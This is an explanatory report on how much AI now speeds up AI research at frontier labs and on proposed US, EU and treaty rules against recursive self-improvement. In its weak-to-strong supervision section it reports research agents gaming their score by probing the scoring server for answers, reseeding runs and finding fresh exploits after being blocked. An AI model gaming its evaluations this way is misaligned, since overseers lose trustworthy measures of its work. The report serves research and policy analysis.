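This doesn't mean that Claude can make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already removed most of the inefficiency from the code for frontier models. Anthropic says this too, and recommends comparing the models' results with each other. That comparison shows very fast improvement at one kind of work, in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can check every attempt within minutes.

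The second test is about judgement. Anthropic searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It picked the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

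The test cannot show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A second researcher of equal skill would also tend to look better at those moments.

As a check, Anthropic also tested another 127 moments, at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A rough calculation can treat every moment in research as one kind or the other. If the judge prefers a model's suggestion 64 percent of the time when the researcher's move is bad and 20 percent when it is good, the model would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were bad, which is presumably not the case.

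The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more interesting, because both models faced the same selection. With 129 cases, the rise is about twice the statistical error expected if the two results were independent. It is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence for any long extrapolation. Anthropic calls it an early signal, which seems right.

### The weak-to-strong supervision project

The strongest case for automated research so far comes from the safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. In the experiment, the weak model stands in for the human supervisors.

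The weak teacher was a small model with about half a billion parameters, and the strong student had about four billion. Both belong to Qwen, a family of Chinese models with public weights. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labels the training examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the student learns from those labels. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers (PGR):

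$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P$ is the student's accuracy with the method, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

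Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. Then they started nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the code for the earlier methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97, closing almost the whole gap. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent per hour.

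The agents had some good ideas, several of them in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One fairly simple method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. Another, which scored 0.75, checked each of the teacher's labels against the way the strong model groups similar examples, and kept the half that fitted best. The researchers call this second method "alien", though they could still understand it. They report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing solutions would have.

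The comparison with people makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, against the agents' 800. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the agents' hours are cheap and a company can buy thousands of them, which may matter more than whether agents or people get more done per hour.

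People also helped more than the headline result suggests. Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps went straight to full experiments, whereas agents with no set workflow ran small tests first.

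The researchers also tested whether the agents' two best methods worked on two new tasks: judging whether maths solutions were correct and judging whether code was correct. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse.

In a harder test, the team tried only one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. The method relies on the strong model's own preferences between answers, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of asking for those preferences gave too weak a signal. It also seems not to be the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure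 is not decisive, but anyone who cites the 97 percent should mention it, because a company gains little from methods that only work on small models.

The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. When the researchers blocked these methods, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours.

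Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But agents that can check their score without limit will partly fit their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably slightly too high. The score of 0.94 on maths is more reassuring.

Anthropic chose this problem because it suits automation unusually well. It has a single score to maximise, and each training run takes less than two hours. Most alignment research has no such score. Anthropic suggests that running a large number of experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, and that the difficult part of research may become designing good evaluations. I think the project's most plausible lesson for AI research generally is that where people can write a reliable score, agents can already take over most of the remaining work.

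### Measurements from outside the companies

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic cites METR's figures for Claude models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. The horizon used to double about every seven months and has lately doubled about every four. METR could only say that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model.

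A model with a twelve-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a researcher for twelve hours, because it fails half of the tasks of that length. An employee with that record would need close supervision. The trend looks much the same at 80 percent reliability, though the tasks are shorter. The tasks also have clear instructions and clear criteria for success. This may explain why OpenAI's staff still have to step in so often on tasks of four to eight hours, which should be well within reach by METR's measure.

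Results on other public tests are similar. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing papers is part of research, but it doesn't involve deciding what is worth finding out.

None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up research inside a frontier developer. A company could measure this with a randomised trial like METR's, assigning some projects to be done with AI and others without it. The company would have to persuade its researchers to give up their agents for a few weeks while its competitors kept theirs.

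### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect measurement of how much faster AI makes each task would not tell us how much faster it makes research. Amdahl's law explains why. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, and the rest takes as long as before. The speed-up of the whole, $S$, is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

If 80 percent of the work runs 10 times faster, the whole takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if better AI cut the time for that 80 percent to zero, the whole would run only 5 times faster, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. In the first example, people would also spend about 71 percent of their time on the part that AI doesn't speed up, compared with 20 percent before.

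The law gives a rough check on Anthropic's poll. A person can produce four times as much only if AI does three-quarters of their work instantly or speeds up an even larger share. That is believable for an engineer who used to write code all day, but less so for someone who spends half the week deciding what to try or waiting for results.

Waiting matters because much of AI research consists of running experiments on scarce chips. An agent can write the code for ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, but running all ten still takes ten times the computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. It therefore doubts that overall progress will keep up with its measures of activity.

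The law can mislead in two ways. First, it treats the mix of work as fixed, but people will rearrange their work to do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who once thought for a week before running an experiment might now let agents run twenty small ones. Second, $p$ can grow as AI takes on more of the work. Human code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic today, but Claude already does some of the reviewing. If AI eventually does every part of the work, the only remaining limits will be computing power and time.

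### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Of the three largest developers, Google DeepMind has given the most sceptical account of its own progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" acceleration means a speed-up of the whole process, which is what Amdahl's law describes. The report also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

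Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic's 80 percent is the share of lines that Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind's 88 percent is the share of changes in which a person played some part. Both figures could be true of the same codebase, and probably are.

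Google DeepMind also tracks its models' abilities on an internal index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. The index is better evidence than lines of code because it measures what research produces. AI could still be helping a lot, though, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without help. A steady rate might therefore mean that AI is contributing substantially.

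On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu also credited RSI with the faster pace of releases. The lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

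RSI could be a major factor in October's and November's progress even if there was no significant acceleration in October. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps people build its successors, and Faisal notes that he stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own. AI can do a large part of the work without making research much faster overall. If writing code were only a fifth of the work, for instance, even instant code would make research just 25 percent faster. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of faster research, because they were variants of one generation and a company can choose when to launch them.

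The setting probably matters too. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report would have raised awkward questions about safeguards, whereas claiming to have self-improving AI in an interview after a run of product launches makes a company look good. Both statements come from interested parties, but the October report rests on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu's remark, as reported, includes none. The report deserves more weight unless Google DeepMind publishes newer figures.

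Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) makes a claim that would matter more if true: agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. This may only mean that agents start jobs within a budget that people set, which is routine. If they also choose between competing projects, that would be a real change, because all three companies otherwise describe that choice as people's work.

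### Assistance, partial automation and full RSI

The claim that AI heavily assists AI research is well supported. The evidence comes from all three companies and from measures as different as merged code and unattended office hours, and even Google DeepMind's sceptical report supports it.

AI systems have also automated parts of AI research, but unevenly. Agents can take over a piece of research almost completely when someone has specified the goal and a computer can check the result, as in the code speed-up test and the supervision project. People still do much of the directing when the goal is vague or success is hard to recognise. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development is consistent with this pattern, but it doesn't mean that research is 26 percent faster. Similarly, "over 80 percent of code" doesn't mean over 80 percent of research.

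By their own accounts, none of these companies has achieved full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic rates none of its research tasks as fully automated, and people at OpenAI still choose the projects. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August that current technology was far from letting a model redesign itself and develop new models independently (reported by 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). Sekhon compared today's use of models to help design parts of other models to using steam engines to build the next steam engines.

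The biggest unknown is how much AI speeds up AI research overall. The speed-up is probably greater than zero and well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for their own output, but that range includes both a slight gain and a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Two figures especially worth watching are the share of code changes at Google DeepMind that need a person (88 percent) and the share of cases in which Claude improves on a researcher's good decision (20 percent). A model that often improved on good decisions would be ready to take over some of the choices that people still make.

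## What would the proposed bans forbid?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to prohibit AI that improves AI. Proposals to ban it range from a scientists' statement with no legal force to a Senate bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A few would ban the activity itself. Others would ban models that reach some level of ability, whether or not anyone uses them to improve AI, and one draft treaty would restrict AI research, including research done by people.

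### Statements and campaign plans

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. One of the red lines they agreed on was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so the red line covers a model that builds its successor as well as one that changes its own weights.

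The condition is fairly mild. A company would meet it if its staff approved each project and helped with it, and the scientists did not specify how much help is enough. Staff could arguably meet the approval requirement by approving a plan that nobody understands. The statement sets no penalties and no end date, but it asks governments to register large models and training runs.

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published later in 2024, proposes that governments prohibit, among other things, AIs improving other AIs. The aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. The plan relies on national licensing at first and an international treaty later.

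In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, published the best-known campaign text, a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't mention self-improvement or restrict any particular method of developing AI. A developer could therefore automate its entire research staff without breaching the prohibition, provided that it stopped before the models became superintelligent, though it might not be able to tell when to stop.

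The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and also rejects designs that could improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist shutdown.

None of these texts was meant to be a statute, and none defines its terms precisely enough for a court to apply. They have mainly influenced later proposals. For example, the U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the October 2025 statement in its findings.

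### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has published a much more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

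The treaty's first tool is a limit on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low enough to forbid anyone from training some existing models again, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

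To make the limit enforceable, the treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 can perform about $8 \times 10^{15}$. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring threshold in around two weeks and the prohibited one in about four years. Someone with a legal private cluster could therefore evade monitoring fairly easily but would struggle to train anything the treaty bans outright.

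Limits on computation don't stop progress, because better algorithms can make AI more capable with the same computation. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover certain kinds of machine learning research at first and might expand. Each country would pass its own laws banning such research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a superintelligence project themselves.

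The treaty is broader than a ban on self-improvement. One of its aims is to stop AI before it can automate AI research, but it would also forbid a graduate student from doing the same work by hand. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that a single discovery could undermine limits on specialised chips. A single 2017 paper introduced the algorithm behind current language models. If a similar breakthrough made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, limits on specialised chips would not help, and governments would need far more intrusive measures that would also fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. They think this would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and that police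 and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

The figure of 99.9 percent is a guess, but the broader point is plausible, since few scientists would risk prison for a paper and companies couldn't openly fund the work. Deciding what to ban is harder. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but a method that makes training cheaper would help both a hospital training a model to read scans and anyone trying to build superintelligence. Ideas are also harder to regulate than chips, which are big, expensive and countable.

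Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They present it as a goal and include a staged version that starts from present conditions.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The strictest bill in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced it in September 2026. The bill does more than ban superintelligence, and its most important part for automated research is a list of warning signs.

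The ban on superintelligence is permanent. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter. It included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people in the field would call such a system AGI, which OpenAI was founded to build.

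The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes $10^{25}$ operations or more, ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It could last for years if there were delays in getting money from Congress for the department or finding someone to run it. Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

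The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and "deploy" includes using it only inside the company.

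The bill would ban AI that improves AI, though it doesn't use those words as its test. It mentions "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. The ban depends on what a system can do, so a company that had a model with the banned capabilities would break the law even if it used the model only for unrelated work, such as writing poetry.

How much this covers depends on how the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" is read. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, takes it to outlaw frontier models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration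 to the use of AI in research and development. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a doubling meets the bill's standard of "greatly accelerate".

The bill's defenders could reply that automating "the process" of AI research and development could mean automating the whole process, which no current model can do alone. On this reading, models that write code and run experiments under direction would be covered only by the words "greatly accelerate", if at all. But applying those words would require measuring the acceleration, which the developers themselves haven't managed to do. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration overall in October, and a company with such a result could argue that its models are legal while a rival's very similar ones are not. A bill with long prison sentences should probably settle this in its definitions, but this one leaves it to a court.

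Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. Attempts to get around the rules would also count as violations, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The recklessness standard matters because models often develop abilities that nobody aimed for. A developer who ignored obvious signs that a model in training would be able to automate research might be liable, even if the aim was a better customer service agent.

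The new department would enforce these rules by monitoring frontier systems throughout their life, supervising the removal of dangerous abilities and overseeing the destruction of any superintelligence. A company could apparently make a banned model legal by training the dangerous ability out of it. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for AI research ability, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

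The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as one tool. Its domestic rules would apply whether or not other countries joined such agreements.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

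Casar seems to be planning for that. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against RSI alone would be an important priority in the new Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the longer September bill. That doesn't help much, because a bill about RSI alone would have to define RSI, the one term the September bill leaves undefined.

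Sanders had already tried to restrict the hardware instead. On 25 March 2026, he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate version of his data centre bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would slow automated research by limiting the supply of computing power, but would not forbid any use of existing data centres.

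### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, has proposed the bill that comes closest to banning self-improvement by name. No text of the bill appears to be public. Khanna gave a summary to CNBC, which reported on it on 28 September 2026, and he does not seem to have introduced the bill since. All the available information about its scope therefore comes from that summary and journalists' paraphrases of it.

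According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. The bill would therefore create a licensing system in which these activities are prohibited by default. Once the agency is running, it could permit any amount of self-improvement.

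The second ban is reasonably clear. An engineer can check whether a model has rewritten its own shutdown mechanism, and hardly anyone would defend letting it do so. The first ban is unclear because "self-improve" could cover only a model changing its own weights, or also a model helping people build its successor. It's also unclear whether "on their own" applies to self-improvement or only to changes in objectives and controls. If it applies to both, having a person approve each step might be enough to keep a project legal. A sentence in the final text could resolve this, and would probably matter more than the rest of the bill.

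According to the bill's summary, employees would face criminal charges for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. But the summary lists no penalty for running a self-improving model inside a laboratory with all its safeguards on, unless the bill counts internal use as deployment, as the Sanders–Casar bill does.

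Khanna's enforcement plan is more detailed than his definition. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for sandboxes, air gaps (which physically separate a computer from outside networks) and kill switches, and would regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

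The auditors may be the most useful part, because self-improvement happens inside a company, often with models the public hasn't seen. Without auditors, an outside regulator would have to rely on what the company chose to report.

### Bills that would let a regulator decide

Most other bills in Congress leave self-improvement legal but let an official intervene. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R), comes closest to being an exception. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called it the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement and the pace of development.

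The draft would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or to limit the inputs used to develop them. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

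That seems right, but it would be CAISI's choice. The same clause would let a lenient administration require very little oversight, or none. But the draft avoids the problem with the Sanders–Casar bill, because Congress would not have to write a definition in 2026 that still made sense in 2030. For example, CAISI could start by requiring a person to approve each training run, then tighten the rule if approval became a formality.

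SAFE would also put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft on its first day back in January 2027, the oversight rules would begin around July 2028, a few months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

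Hashim and colleagues compare SAFE with two other serious bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but would leave the testing to independent organisations. Requiring a licence for release does little to limit self-improvement if the company can keep using the model internally while it waits for a licence, or without ever applying for one.

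The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is an emergency measure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported in July that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. The department could presumably use this power against a self-improving system, but only after deciding that the system was dangerous.

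### A bill that only measures

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would forbid nothing. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced it after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

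*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, lists three measures. CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models. Federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work goes through without human review and how the company arrived at them. Federal tests of frontier models before release would have to check whether the models can conduct AI research on their own.

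The power to ask for internal figures would be the most informative of these, because an evaluator could ask every developer the same question and at least get comparable answers. The amount of unreviewed work is also a better measure of lost human control than the share of code that AI writes.

However, the authority is to "request" the figures, and it applies to agreements between the government and companies that work with federal evaluators. A developer could perhaps decline to answer or leave the agreement. The release mentions no penalty.

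Enforcing a ban would also require this kind of information. The Sanders–Casar bill's test of whether a model "greatly" accelerates research can't be applied without measuring the acceleration, and Whitesides says the government currently has no reliable way to do so. People who disagree about a ban could therefore agree on the bill to gather this information, which may be why it has a sponsor from each party.

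The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Duration | Penalty | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance | No end date | None | None | Scientists' statement |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | AIs improving AIs, among other things | Aims at 20 years without superintelligence | Left to national law | National licensing bodies, then a treaty | Campaign plan |
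| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None | None | Public statement |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP; research toward superintelligence | Until it is safe, perhaps decades | National laws; sanctions on states | Coalition led by the US and China | Draft with no government behind it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Permanent for superintelligence; separate pause on training from $10^{25}$ operations until rules exist | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | New Department of AI | Introduced; lapses in January 2027 |
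| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own controls | Until guardrails exist and an agency approves | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or unauthorised deployment | New federal agency | Summary only |
| SAFE AI Act | Nothing directly; CAISI could require human oversight and limit growth in abilities | Most powers begin after 18 months | Blocked releases; liability to third parties | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
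| Whitesides–Harrigan bill | Nothing | Not applicable | None stated | CAISI, which would measure | Introduced |

### What existing law requires

California regulates how frontier developers use models internally, mostly by requiring them to document and report it. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Each must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

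California's SB 53 does not prohibit self-improvement, but it requires a company to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised in its framework to halt at some level of automated research, breaking that promise would be illegal. This is the closest current American law comes to a ban on self-improvement, but it is weak because the company writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

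Cappelletti reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Both laws leave companies free to use AI to build better AI.

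Of these laws, only the European Union's AI Act refers to the subject fairly directly. Its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law, list the risk of models "training other models". Companies that provide the most capable general models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists automating AI research among the abilities they should consider when they look for systemic risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

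These duties require companies to manage a risk, and a company that managed it well could automate as much research as it wanted. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal research and sold only weaker ones in Europe would have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply to the strongest one.

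## Which work at the companies would each ban stop?

An AI system that chose its own research directions and trained its successor without human help would violate almost every proposed ban, but no company says it has one. The bans differ mainly in how they treat work that AI already does at frontier developers, such as writing code, fixing failed training runs and grading training data. OpenAI's automated research intern would be legal under a rule that only requires human approval, but illegal under a rule against any use of AI in AI research. Whether it would be legal under Khanna's bill or the Sanders–Casar bill depends on terms that nobody has defined.

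### Four rules applied to the work

The mildest rule would forbid AI to improve AI without human approval, as the scientists in Beijing proposed. Khanna's bill would forbid models to recursively self-improve until an agency approves. A total ban would forbid any use of AI in AI research. None of the main bills in Congress goes that far, but ControlAI's plan to prohibit AIs from improving other AIs comes close, and so does the slogan "Ban RSI" if RSI is read broadly. The Sanders–Casar pause would instead stop work on any system whose training takes $10^{25}$ operations or more, whether people or AI do the work.

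The table lists six kinds of work, then OpenAI's intern and its planned automated researcher. The last column covers only the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which also bans models that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

| Work | Ban on improvement without human approval | Khanna's bill, from its summary | Ban on any AI use in AI research | Sanders–Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
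| AI tunes chip code | Allowed if a person approves the new code | Unclear if the code speeds up training of the model's successor | Banned, unless tuning counts as engineering | Banned for models above the threshold; unclear for code that many models share |
| Agents write code that people review | Allowed | Unclear whether helping people counts as self-improvement | Banned, unless coding counts as engineering | Banned for models above the threshold |
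| Agents debug training runs | Unclear whether one approval covers every change | Unclear, for the same reason as code | Banned, unless debugging counts as engineering | Banned above the threshold, because the run itself must stop |
| Agents run experiments that people chose | Allowed if approving the experiment is enough | Unclear, for the same reason as code | Banned | Unclear for small experiments that inform a large model |
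| Models generate or grade training data | Unclear whether a person must approve the data or only the method | Unclear, for the same reason as code | Banned | Unclear if the company stores the data for later |
| A system chooses directions and trains its successor alone | Banned | Banned until an agency approves | Banned | Banned above the threshold, allowed below it |
| OpenAI's 2026 research intern | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned | Probably allowed, but with much less to do |
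| OpenAI's planned 2028 researcher | Unclear; depends on the supervision | Probably banned until an agency approves | Banned | Banned if it needs a new training run above the threshold |

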